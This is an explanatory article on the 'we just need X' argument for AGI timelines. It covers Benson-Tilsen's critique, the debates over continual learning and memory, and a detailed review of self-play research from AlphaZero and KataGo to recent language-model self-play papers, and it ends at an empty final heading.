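# The "we just need X" argument about when AGI will arrive

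## What the argument says and who makes it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do, and learn to do, roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People who forecast its arrival often start from what present systems lack. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) compared the best models of the day with a well-educated adult on ten broad mental abilities. They found one gap that ordinary engineering would probably not close, which was that the models could not keep learning after their developers released them. They argued that AGI may require only one breakthrough there, plus routine work on the smaller gaps. Adam Khoja put the chance of reaching AGI at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

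The argument is that today's systems lack some ingredient, X, that X is coming, and that AGI is therefore near. X can be a capability, such as memory, or a training method, and sometimes it is a short list. People who make the argument in conversation tend to say "we just need X", and by "just" they mean that nothing else important is missing.

### The terms of the debate

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a very large network of simple connected units. Developers train it to predict text, then usually train it further with feedback and reward. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, and the weights hold what the model has learned. Transformer's January 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the weights start out random and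 training adjusts them little by little until the network responds usefully to its input.

The developer freezes a model's weights on release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. When the chatbot seems to remember a user a week later, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Several of the proposed ingredients would change this.

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution that gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by each year. Khoja's two figures are a rough version of that. Many people instead give a single date or a phrase like "about a decade".

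The term "AGI" causes the most trouble. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. Khoja and Hiscott define it as a score above 95% on a battery of tests covering their ten abilities, each weighted equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system with the whole range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 must work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. An ingredient could raise a model's score above 95% and still leave it far from passing Hassabis's test. Two people can therefore agree about X but disagree about whether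 it leads to AGI, because they define AGI differently.

### Where the label comes from

The name "we just need X" goes back to *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a post of 8 July 2023 by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Benson-Tilsen (2023) went through several arguments for expecting AGI soon and said why each left him unconvinced. One was an intuition he said he often encountered, that once we have X, "it will go all the way" in combination with some Y.

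He spelled out one case in which X is self-play, where a system trains by competing with, or setting tasks for, copies of itself. The reasoning is that today's algorithms can learn anything with enough data, but data is limited and developers are using it up. Self-play generates endless data, so systems will be able to learn without limit and AGI will come soon.

His list of Xs has nine entries. He gives most of them without explanation, but what their proponents hope to gain is fairly standard:

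- Memory would let a system hold on to facts and events beyond a single conversation.
- Self-play would supply endless practice that gets harder as the system gets better.
- Continual learning would let a system improve lastingly from new experience after release, without losing old skills.
- Curricula would put training material in a sensible order, from easy to hard, so that each stage prepares for the next.
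- AIs doing AI research would add a great many researchers, who could then look for whatever else is missing.
- Learning to learn would make a system better at picking up new skills in general.
- Neural networks that modify their own weights would decide for themselves what to change, where at present an outside training procedure does so.
- Sparsity means using only a small part of a network for any one input, which would let networks grow much larger without a matching rise in cost.
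- Learning over long time horizons would let a system learn from actions whose results show up only after weeks or months.

These are different kinds of things. Memory is something a system would have, while self-play and curricula are ways to train it. Some entries overlap, since a network that kept modifying its own weights after release would be one route to continual learning. AI research by AI is an unusual entry because it would produce other ingredients.

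The post also describes the closely related "no blockers" intuition, the belief that AGI could come at any time because no remaining obstacle is visible. Benson-Tilsen observes that "we just need X" can turn into "no blockers" overnight when somebody publishes a paper that works out some version of X. He accepts neither, mainly because not seeing an obstacle is no reason to think a design will work.

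Benson-Tilsen objects to how people become confident about when AGI will arrive, but he isn't sure that it is far away. In 2023 he gave it a 3% to 10% chance within ten to fifteen years and a further 40% to 45% over the following 45 or so, with a median around 2075, though he had very little confidence in any of these numbers. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he still held essentially all of it. He added in a comment that anyone with a median of about 2029 was overconfident, unless they knew something decisive that he did not, and that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2029 below 0.05% was also overconfident.

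### One gap, opposite conclusions

Benson-Tilsen was answering optimists, who say that current systems lack X but that X is near, so AGI is near too. Sceptics can just as easily use the lack of X to argue that AGI is far off.

An optimist who makes this argument needs X to be sufficient, meaning that current systems plus X are AGI, and to be close. A sceptic needs X to be necessary, meaning that there is no AGI without it, and to be a long way off. The sceptic can also grant that many other things are missing, though each of those would be a problem for the optimist.

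The two sides have engaged each other most directly on continual learning. In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott reported that it was the only one of their ten areas in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. To judge how much that mattered, they sorted AI advances into three sizes: "business-as-usual" research and engineering, which accounts for most progress; "standard breakthroughs", on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024; and "paradigm shifts", on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the network design LLMs use. They expected business-as-usual work to deal with the gaps in vision, hearing, speed and factual reliability. They thought continual learning would require a standard breakthrough, but probably not a paradigm shift.

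Khoja and Hiscott's forecast depends mostly on that classification, and the support for it is weak. They concede that the timing and solution of this gap are less certain than those of any other. Their main evidence is that the large companies are now working on the problem, together with remarks by Hassabis, by Sam Altman of OpenAI and by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said that many ideas close to existing ones might work. All three have products to sell, and their remarks are better evidence of effort than of progress. In a later note to the article, Khoja nevertheless wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his dates.

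The sceptical version had appeared in the same month, and Khoja and Hiscott were partly replying to it. In *AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works independently. Karpathy's standard was an AI agent that one could hire like an employee or an intern. He said nobody did so yet because the agents did not work. They were not intelligent enough, handled images and sound too poorly, could not operate a computer properly, and had no continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He thought it would take about ten years to work through all of this.

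The same missing capability appears in a forecast with a median about three years away and in another of about ten years. The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently, and Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that their definition may not match what Karpathy has in mind. They also differ partly because Karpathy listed several gaps and treated none of them as routine. *Continual Learning*, an essay about the same test scores, starts from the same score of zero and concludes that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive.

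The date of Karpathy's figure matters because he soon changed his mind about some of the reasons for it. He later said that coding agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, a remark The Decoder contrasted with his October scepticism. Fortune (2026) reported in March that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating about 80% of it, and that he had hardly typed a line since December. This undercuts the claim that agents simply do not work, at least for programming. It doesn't affect the point about continual learning, since an agent can write excellent code with frozen weights.

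Both uses are still current in 2026. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company to tackle what he regards as a basic fault: models have no good way to update what they know after failing at something. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports that he would not call a system AGI until it could work itself out of difficulties. This is the sceptic's premise that X is necessary, and Tworek gives no date for it in the article. He may well think the fault can be fixed quite soon, since he left to work on it.

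On the optimistic side, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer. Like the sceptics, Hassabis lists unsolved problems. In April 2026 he said researchers must solve continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning before AGI. But by October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

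A few people reject the premise both camps share. According to Transformer, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continual learning is a distraction and that larger versions of current systems will end up doing something indistinguishable from it. In his view, the gap is real, but it isn't delaying AGI, and closing it wouldn't guarantee AGI.

### What forecasters get out of it

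The argument is attractive because it replaces a vague question with one that looks easier to answer. Nobody has built an AGI, so there is no record of how long it takes. It looks much easier to estimate when somebody will solve a particular problem X, such as continual learning, which has a literature, people working on it, and tests that can show progress. If X is all that is missing, AGI will arrive when X does, give or take some engineering. Sceptics make a similar substitution to set an earliest date, arguing that AGI won't arrive before X. Patel put the two versions side by side in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), where he wrote that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves or AGI "is not imminent".

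Knowing what is missing does not settle how long X will take. Interviewing Karpathy, Patel said he could easily identify what the models lacked but had no idea whether continual learning would take five years, ten or fifty. Karpathy, who estimated a decade, said that he had watched predictions in the field succeed and fail for about fifteen years, that the problems seemed to him tractable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". An experienced person's feel for a field is worth something, but the ten years came from that feel and not from the list of missing abilities, which would have fitted five years or twenty equally well.

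Hassabis's forecasts show that the two parts of the argument are only loosely connected. He named memory as a key missing capability in both August 2025 and April 2026, but his date for AGI moved a great deal. Tom's Guide reports that he said five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or a little sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October. The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets give different figures for the months in between. He changed his mind partly because of progress in autonomous agents, which was not on the list of gaps. It can be reasonable to take fast progress in one area as a sign of fast progress elsewhere, but that is an argument from the general pace of the field and depends little on the missing ingredients. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, which is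 one more reason not to treat his dates as purely calculated.

Others changed their timelines too. Early in 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video on why so many experts had longer timelines than a year before. By the time he released it, opinion was shifting back toward shorter timelines, as he recounts in Wiblin (2026), *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

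Benson-Tilsen cares about the argument because he thinks that people working to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI put too much of their effort into plans that will help only if AGI comes within ten years. He repeats the point in a later written debate (Tsvi, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*). In his experience, people who turn down projects that would take several decades usually say that AGI will come first.

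## The premises, and the step from a missing part to a finished system

Written out in full, the optimist's version of the argument has three premises:

1. Current systems lack X.
2. X will be available soon.
3. Current systems plus X are AGI.

If all three are true, AGI is near, allowing some time to put the parts together. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. People who make the argument mostly discuss the first two, describing what the models get wrong and then the research that might fix it. They tend to leave the third unstated, implied only by the word "just".

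Premise 3 is harder to satisfy under some definitions of AGI than others. Benson-Tilsen's definition in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* is demanding. It requires a system that changes the world the way humanity has, by working out how to figure things out and then using the results to build powerful things.

### What a failure can show

Most of the evidence for premise 1 consists of model failures that the lack of X would explain. If that explanation is correct, systems without X will keep failing in the same way, and X is necessary if an AGI must not fail in that way. This assumes that the problem can't be solved without X. It also gives no evidence about the other things the system can't do, whereas premise 3 is a claim about all of them.

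The explanation is often in doubt too. In 2025 Claude, Anthropic's model, got stuck in loops while playing the children's video game Pokémon. The example came up that year in a debate between Benson-Tilsen, writing as Tsvi, and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. Demski blamed a lack of working space, because Claude had to keep summarising its history to make room and so could not see that it was repeating itself. Commenters on the debate had other diagnoses. One blamed a general weakness at pursuing goals through long series of actions, another mentioned poor vision, and another thought that nobody had trained the model on anything similar. Each diagnosis suggests a different X, and we can't tell from the loops alone which is right.

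Even with the right diagnosis, there is a long way to go. Imagine an assistant that forgets its user. A bookkeeper works with it every day, and every morning she has to tell it again that one client closes its books in June. Premise 1 is plainly true of her assistant. Now give it a complete record of every conversation they have ever had. It remembers June. To do her job, though, it would also have to:

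- find the one remark that matters among many thousands;
- notice when the client moves its closing date and the old remark no longer applies;
- work out, after she has corrected three invoices, what they had in common, and apply the lesson to a fourth that looks quite different;
- come up with a sensible way to treat an arrangement that no textbook covers.

A complete record doesn't guarantee any of these abilities. The assistant may already have them but be unable to show them because it forgets, in which case adding memory would achieve a great deal. Or it may lack them all, and nobody has noticed because it never got far enough to need them. The bookkeeper can't tell which is true until somebody adds the memory.

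One commenter on the debate, Noosphere89, argued that memory and continual learning were close to being the only bottleneck, and that these two gaps explain most of what LLMs can't do. The commenter said people usually reach a large insight by holding on to small ones and building on them, so a model that loses the small ones never gets that far.

Benson-Tilsen replied that this was "we just need X" again, with no reason given for thinking X would be enough. He said brains are intelligent partly "because" neurons keep learning, but you could equally say they are intelligent "because" neurons can carry out any computation. An ordinary computer can do that too, and that doesn't make it intelligent. Another participant objected that Noosphere89 had offered an argument, even if Benson-Tilsen thought it was a bad one. The objection seems right, because if two gaps account for every known failure,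 that is some reason to suspect there isn't a third. But the reason is weak, since a system that keeps losing track of where it is in a task never reaches the work that would reveal a third gap.

Benson-Tilsen thinks more is missing. He wrote in 2023 that an LLM would still not pick up new analogies quickly, form new concepts or rework its old ones, even if developers trained it continually with something like present methods. If he is right, premise 3 is false for that form of continual learning. But he gives little evidence for this claim. When Demski asked why he believed it, he declined to give a full answer and referred mainly to his experience of thinking hard and watching others do so.

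### Why a bridge stands

Benson-Tilsen's main objection applies to premise 3 whatever X is. A bridge stands because somebody arranged its parts to carry the load. Someone who sees nothing in a sketch of a bridge that would make it fall may just know little about bridges. Similarly, he thinks people picture an AI system with X added, notice nothing that would stop it from being an AGI, and conclude that it would be one. He points out that most computer programs don't keep gaining abilities without limit, so we need a reason to believe that a particular program will.

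Benson-Tilsen meant that even an intelligent person with plenty of steel beams can't build a bridge without understanding something about loads and steel. Demski had at first taken him to mean that beams don't assemble themselves, which would be a poor argument, since thousands of capable people are trying to assemble them. After Benson-Tilsen clarified, Demski thought that people who had gone to the trouble of collecting the beams would probably manage to build the bridge. He compared his own picture of how superhuman AI might come soon to an architect who throws in so many beams that the pile rises above the water and you can technically drive across. Benson-Tilsen answered that the pile would collapse under the first truck.

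They disagree here about how exact a design intelligence needs. Developers who keep adding computing power and training methods may well find a working arrangement if many rough ones would do, but probably won't if only a few work. The history of real bridges partly supports both sides. Masons built stone arches for many centuries before anyone could calculate the forces in them, so full understanding can't be a requirement. But they relied heavily on copying arches that had stood, and AI developers have no existing AGI to copy.

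Benson-Tilsen accepted that bridges become far more likely once people are trying to build them, but he denied that this was enough for a forecast of "a few years". He said you would also want to have seen a proof of concept for the core elements. Demski thought today's LLMs partly provided one, since he could talk to his computer as he would to a person. Benson-Tilsen replied that people conclude from this that LLMs are more generally intelligent than anyone expected, when they should also conclude that holding a conversation takes less general intelligence than anyone thought. Demski partly agreed, and said he had expected such fluency to come with much more real understanding.

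Near the end of the debate, Demski wrote out what his forecast required. He was forecasting systems that do almost anything better than people, which is more than AGI usually means. He reasoned that for AI to start improving itself explosively before 2030, AI research assistants capable of major innovations would have to arrive before the money for scaling ran out around 2028. They could come from one or two major changes in training, or from larger models without such a change. He wasn't sure this was plausible, and his probability had fallen from about 50% to about 30%. One person's change of mind doesn't prove much, but this one came when he stated the hidden premise. Benson-Tilsen still could not see how anyone would get to 30%.

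### When somebody publishes a version of X

The same objection applies to the "no blockers" intuition, that AGI could come at any time because no known obstacle remains. Suppose someone accepts all three premises, with memory as X, and then a laboratory publishes a paper on a new kind of memory for LLMs. Premise 2 seems to have come true, and premise 1 will be out of date as soon as developers adopt the method. Premise 3 now amounts to saying that existing systems with this method added are AGI, so someone who already believed it sees no obstacle left.

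But the paper was about memory. It may have tested whether a model can recall a fact from last week, but it almost certainly did not test whether such a model has everything else AGI requires. Premise 3 is no better supported than before, although the whole forecast now depends on it. The published method may also be much weaker than the memory the person had in mind.

This way of thinking would be sound for someone with a finished design. An engineer who has done all the calculations for a long bridge and lacks only a strong enough steel can start building when a mill produces it. To Benson-Tilsen, the "no blockers" intuition sounds like a claim to have such a design, but he doubts that the people who hold it would say they have one. He suspects they believe that you can make an AGI without a design for it.

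### Where things do just work

Sometimes you can succeed without a design, and the 2023 post concedes three such cases.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave the example of animal breeding. Breeders have produced faster horses and woollier sheep while knowing almost nothing about how the animals work inside, and the method works unless something gets in the way. Benson-Tilsen argues that this is because breeders start with animals that evolution has already made to work and only have to choose among them, whereas AI developers start with a network of random weights. If AI developers were instead mixing and altering detailed computer copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

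LLMs complicate this answer. Training starts from random weights, but the training data is an enormous amount of writing by people who can think, and perhaps the network can learn the essential methods of thought from it. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would change his view, but he doesn't believe it. Mathematicians publish proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts, dropped ideas and small hunches that led to them, so the proofs a network trains on don't show how people arrived at them. Demski accepts that a person's writing reveals little of what happened in their head, but he expects "more of the same" to recover enough of it. Neither had direct evidence. The disagreement matters because if Demski is right, training an LLM is more like breeding than Benson-Tilsen allows.

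Familiar engineering tasks also tend to succeed by default. Someone who has designed twenty pumps can assume that a sketch of the next one will turn into a working pump, unless it requires, say, a metal with impossible properties. The sketch leaves out hundreds of details, but the designer already knows how to fill them in. Nobody has built an AGI, so according to Benson-Tilsen, nobody has the equivalent knowledge.

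But developers have built many LLMs, which gives them a narrower kind of experience. In the debate, Demski made modest predictions for the next few years, including that models would handle longer inputs and use software tools better. He asked whether Benson-Tilsen would count even these as steel turning into bridges by chance. That would be unreasonable, because these improvements are like the twenty-first pump, the next in a series that developers already know how to build. Khoja and Hiscott's "business-as-usual" gaps, such as vision and speed, probably belong in the same category. Premise 3 gets the same support only if AGI is one more model in the series, which is what the two sides disagree about.

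Another premise is that when thousands of people compete in a market to do something possible, somebody will usually find out how. Applied to AI, this means that someone will make AGI unless some strong obstacle stops everyone. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is roughly true, but that it only brings us back to the question of how much people still have to discover. He says people make an accounting mistake when they use it to show that we already understand enough. They argue that nothing more needs discovering because somebody else would discover whatever was missing.

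Competition also helps most with the problems that competitors are working on. Benson-Tilsen does not think OpenAI and its rivals are mostly working on the ideas that AGI needs, so he sees little benefit in their going faster. Demski replied that the companies have changed course when they needed to, first by training models on human feedback for ChatGPT in 2022 and then by training them to reason in 2024. He added that an AI researcher whose experiment fails can try another. His argument makes it more believable that the companies will find whatever is missing. But an optimist who relies on it can no longer say "just", because the claim is now that the companies will find X and then anything else that turns out to be needed, which could take many more rounds of research.

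### Systems that nobody designed

The most natural reply to the bridge objection is that machine learning doesn't work like bridge building. Nobody designed the parts of an LLM that write a sonnet or correct a program. Developers chose a network, a training method and a lot of data, and training produced the rest. They still understand only a little of the result. They built a system that could use language without first having a theory of language, and they still don't have such a theory.

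Benson-Tilsen agrees that you can make something that performs a task without understanding much of how it does so, but he disputes how far this point extends. He describes the abilities of current systems as filling a "lower-dimensional submanifold" of the space of possible abilities. A submanifold is a surface or curve inside a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room. The sheet can grow until it touches every wall and still take up practically none of the room's volume. He thinks a model can similarly master thousands more tasks and make no progress in some direction that general intelligence requires. In the debate he compared this with the history of transport. Carriages with one horse gave way to carriages with two, four and eight, but nobody should have concluded that horses would one day pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after several other inventions.

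The picture is useful only if there is a direction in which the models are not moving. As evidence, Benson-Tilsen cited their poor performance on truly novel problems, the huge amount of data they need, and how much more a person could do with the same knowledge. Demski agreed that all three described the models of the time, but he did not think they were permanent. On data, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Entrants had reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski said that small budgets could explain the gap, and that he would have expected even GPT-2's level to be impossible if the limit were fundamental. The result counts against a strict limit but leaves open whether the entrants' methods would work at a larger scale.

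Demski also worried that critics could keep defining creativity as whatever AI had not yet done. They could then say it was still missing however much AI improved, because nobody had said in advance what would count as progress toward it.

A system can work even if nobody understands why, and premise 3 could be true even if nobody can show it. But anyone confident in the premise still needs reasons. Without a theory, those have to come from experience, such as earlier cases in which one addition made a comparable difference.

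### The gap in the sceptic's version

The sceptic's argument works only if X is both necessary for AGI and a long way off. A list of failures may support the first claim but not the second, because something necessary can still be easy to get.

Benson-Tilsen's argument in his debate with Demski is weak at the step from premises to conclusion. He argued that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms and that a computer doesn't contain those ideas by default. From this he concluded that, before we look at any evidence, AGI is probably a long way off. Demski denied that this followed, though he accepted both premises except that he thought the ideas were less difficult than Benson-Tilsen did. One commenter accepted that the same reasoning would show that bridges are a long way off, since they really were at most times when there weren't any. Demski answered that simple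 bridges are easy to make and useful, so they were probably never far off once there were people. He added that if you start from how unlikely beams are to form a bridge on their own, nearly everything in the modern world looks improbable.

The rest of Benson-Tilsen's argument is easier to defend. He says there is no strong evidence that we have most of the necessary ideas, so we should admit that we don't know and spread our expectations over a long period. This is an argument against confident scepticism as well as confident optimism.

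Arithmetic is a small example of how a sceptic can go wrong. Demski noted that an LLM working unaided can only multiply numbers up to a certain length, and that larger models raise the limit without removing it. Developers got around the limit by giving the models a calculator. A few years ago, a sceptic might have argued that AGI requires reliable arithmetic, that LLMs were bad at it because of how they are built, and that AGI was therefore far away. The first two claims are reasonable enough, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a calculator could supply what the models lacked. To argue that a missing ingredient means a long delay, a sceptic has to show that it is hard to supply, perhaps by pointing to many serious attempts that failed, and that nothing as simple as a calculator would do instead.

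## Having one version of an ingredient and having all of it: the case of self-play

Benson-Tilsen's second objection to "we just need X" is that the name of an ingredient, such as "memory" or "self-play", usually covers methods that differ enormously in power. Arithmetic was an exception, since a calculator gave language models nearly all they needed. Someone who expects self-play to lead to AGI is imagining a very strong form of it, and can easily think that form has arrived when researchers publish something that also counts as self-play. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a politician who reasons that we must do something, that this is something, and that we must therefore do this.

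Benson-Tilsen doubts that we already have most of what self-play can offer. He thinks the self-play in evolution and in children's games is much richer, and contains more structural ideas, than a program playing against a copy of itself. It can seem that we have most of it because programs trained by self-play play board games better than any human, and because evolution, which also involves creatures competing with their own kind, produced human intelligence.

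### How AlphaZero learns

His example of successful self-play is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns from nothing but the rules. It starts with a neural network whose weights are random, and then repeats a loop:

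1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.
2. Before moving, the program searches. It simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. How often it tried each move gives a new set of probabilities, *π*, which is usually better than the network's first guess because it reflects what happens several moves later.
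3. The program uses *π* to choose moves for both players until the game ends and the rules give the actual result, *z*.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − *π*·log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls its first guess at a move towards what the search found.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

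Each search therefore starts from a better guess than the one before. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay evenly matched.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, then played 100 games against it without losing any. In shogi, it overtook the champion program, Elmo, in under two hours and lost eight of 100 games. The training times are a little misleading because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games throughout, but none of those games came from people.

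The optimist then infers that unlimited data means unlimited learning. AI companies have made much the same case for language models. In the Meta paper *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe the need for ever more data as a fundamental bottleneck and present self-play as a way to remove it. They tested the idea on a model with 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

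### What the board supplied

Board games made learning much easier for AlphaZero. The rules never change. The program can simulate any continuation perfectly and with very little computation, which the search in step 2 requires. The rules also determine who won, so nobody has to judge. A program learning to run a bakery would have none of these advantages. It couldn't simulate the next five years a thousand times before setting the price of bread, and its owners might disagree about whether the five years had gone well.

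AlphaZero is also less general than it may sound. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so each network had endless data about only one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

Children keep changing the game they are playing, whereas AlphaZero's opponent gets better at chess but the rules stay the same. Two children playing shop might start by selling stones for leaves. Then one of them decides that the shop is on a ship, so they have to work out where a customer at sea gets leaves, and soon they are arguing about whether pirates should pay. They are practising bargaining, planning and persuasion without keeping score. In evolution, the challenges change too. When one species becomes faster or better hidden, its predators face a new problem, and a new way of life makes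 new abilities useful.

Besides richness, evolution had billions of years and an immense number of organisms. Some of its success may come from that scale, which developers can at least partly buy.

### A hole in a superhuman Go program

Even extensive self-play can leave gaps in a program's skill at a single game. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly through self-play and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program purely to beat it. The second program won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. This worked even when KataGo searched as many as ten million steps per move. One of the researchers later learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

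KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developers added more of the attackers' positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. These win rates were lower than those against the original program, so the extra training helped, but it did not remove the weakness. Later versions may have done better.

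A likely explanation is that a program and its copy have the same blind spots. Neither sets the trap, so neither gets much practice at escaping it, however many games they play. KataGo still beats almost everyone who doesn't know the trap. But an unlimited supply of self-play games evidently didn't contain everything worth learning about Go.

### Language models that set their own problems

Self-play for language models has no board game to build on, so researchers usually split the work between a proposer, which invents problems, and a solver, which tries to answer them. Both can be the same model with different instructions. This method is meant to keep producing new problems, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on problems written by people eventually runs short of them.

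*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used short computer programs as problems. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program and records the output. The solver sees part of this and works out the rest, which may be the output, a suitable input or the program itself. Python checks the answer. If the solver succeeds on a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, except that the reward is zero when *s* is 0 or 1. A problem that the solver gets right one time in five therefore gives the proposer a reward of 0.8.

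A 7-billion-weight model trained this way raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although the model had trained only on code. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the others kept improving.

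These are good results, but "zero" describes only the self-play stage, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. The proposer's training also mattered less than one might expect. In a separate test on a 7-billion-weight model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8, while training only the solver raised it to 45.4. So about four-fifths of the gain came without the proposer learning to set better problems, whereas AlphaZero depended on an opponent that kept improving.

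Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, doubt that a model can get very far with so little to work on. A person with only a Python interpreter, they argue, could master every detail of Python and still know nothing of what large software projects contain. Their own system works inside real projects, where one model plants bugs and then repairs them, using tests to define the correct behaviour. It gained 10.4 points on one standard software-repair benchmark and 7.8 on a harder one, and it beat a version trained on bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. It needed less human help than that version, but people had written the projects it trained on.

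### How long the gains last

Many of these systems improve for a few rounds and then stop. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) review several that levelled off or got worse, including R-Zero, whose performance peaked early and then declined. In their own small experiment, they estimated how much reusable structure a model could learn from each round's problems. This amount should have grown if self-play worked as claimed, but it rose and fell, and the solver got worse. The measure is new, and they acknowledge that few people have validated it.

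Researchers have a fairly clear idea of what goes wrong. A proposer rewarded for difficulty can get that reward by writing problems that are merely convoluted. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, describe how systems that invent theorems drift towards artificially complex ones of no fundamental interest. Learning can also stall when the solver's answers lose variety. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that self-play made a model's outputs less varied even as its questions got harder. If the solver always answers a problem in the same way, it either always succeeds or always fails, and under a rule like the one in *Absolute Zero* the proposer then gets no reward and stops learning.

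Some remedies work, at least for a while. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a system that remembers its earlier questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. The system kept improving for five rounds, while R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that keeping the problems varied raised an 8-billion-weight solver's score by 4.4 points on average. In *MM-Zero* (2026), the score of a model that reasons about images rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and to 56.6% after five, with no sign of slowing.

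At Stanford, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using 3,323 mathematical problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each problem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a simpler one that might help. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, this 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the original problems than a 671-billion-weight model did. The comparison favors the small model, which made about 1,600 attempts at each problem while the large model made four. More impressively, the system solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

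Bailey and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results to estimate where progress would end. It levelled off at 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference barely larger than the estimates' uncertainty of about 1.1%. The Guide had a much clearer effect on the invented problems. Without it, over 80% of the invented theorems had conclusions of the form "this or that", compared with under 10% of the original set, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Training the proposer also mattered more than it had in *Absolute Zero*. When the researchers froze the proposer, the solver soon mastered everything the proposer could produce.

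The Guide worked partly because the researchers repeatedly read the invented problems, noted what was wrong with them and rewrote the Guide's instructions. They expect a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a useful stepping stone will change as the solver improves.

The best evidence for continued growth comes from very small models. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two networks with random weights and no human data. One writes programs in a tiny language that can express any computation, and the other learns to predict their output. The first network soon wrote some programs that produce the Fibonacci numbers and other familiar sequences. The second became better at predicting real text, images and music, although it had trained on none of them. Its error followed the formula *E* + *AC*^(−*α*),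 where *C* is the computing power used and *E* is a floor, so each tenfold increase in computing power removed the same fraction of the error above the floor.

To check that the programs were improving, Cowsik and colleagues collected them from shorter and longer runs and trained new networks on each collection. Networks trained on programs from the longer runs predicted real data better, so the later programs contained something new to learn. This result is much closer to what the optimist has in mind than a few rounds of rising scores. But the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and the models in most of the other experiments were hundreds of times larger. This kind of self-play also can't teach a network facts such as the capital of Peru, however long it runs. Cowsik and colleagues say that facts about a particular world must come from contact with that world, and they suggest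 combining their method with ordinary training data.

### When a weak version grows

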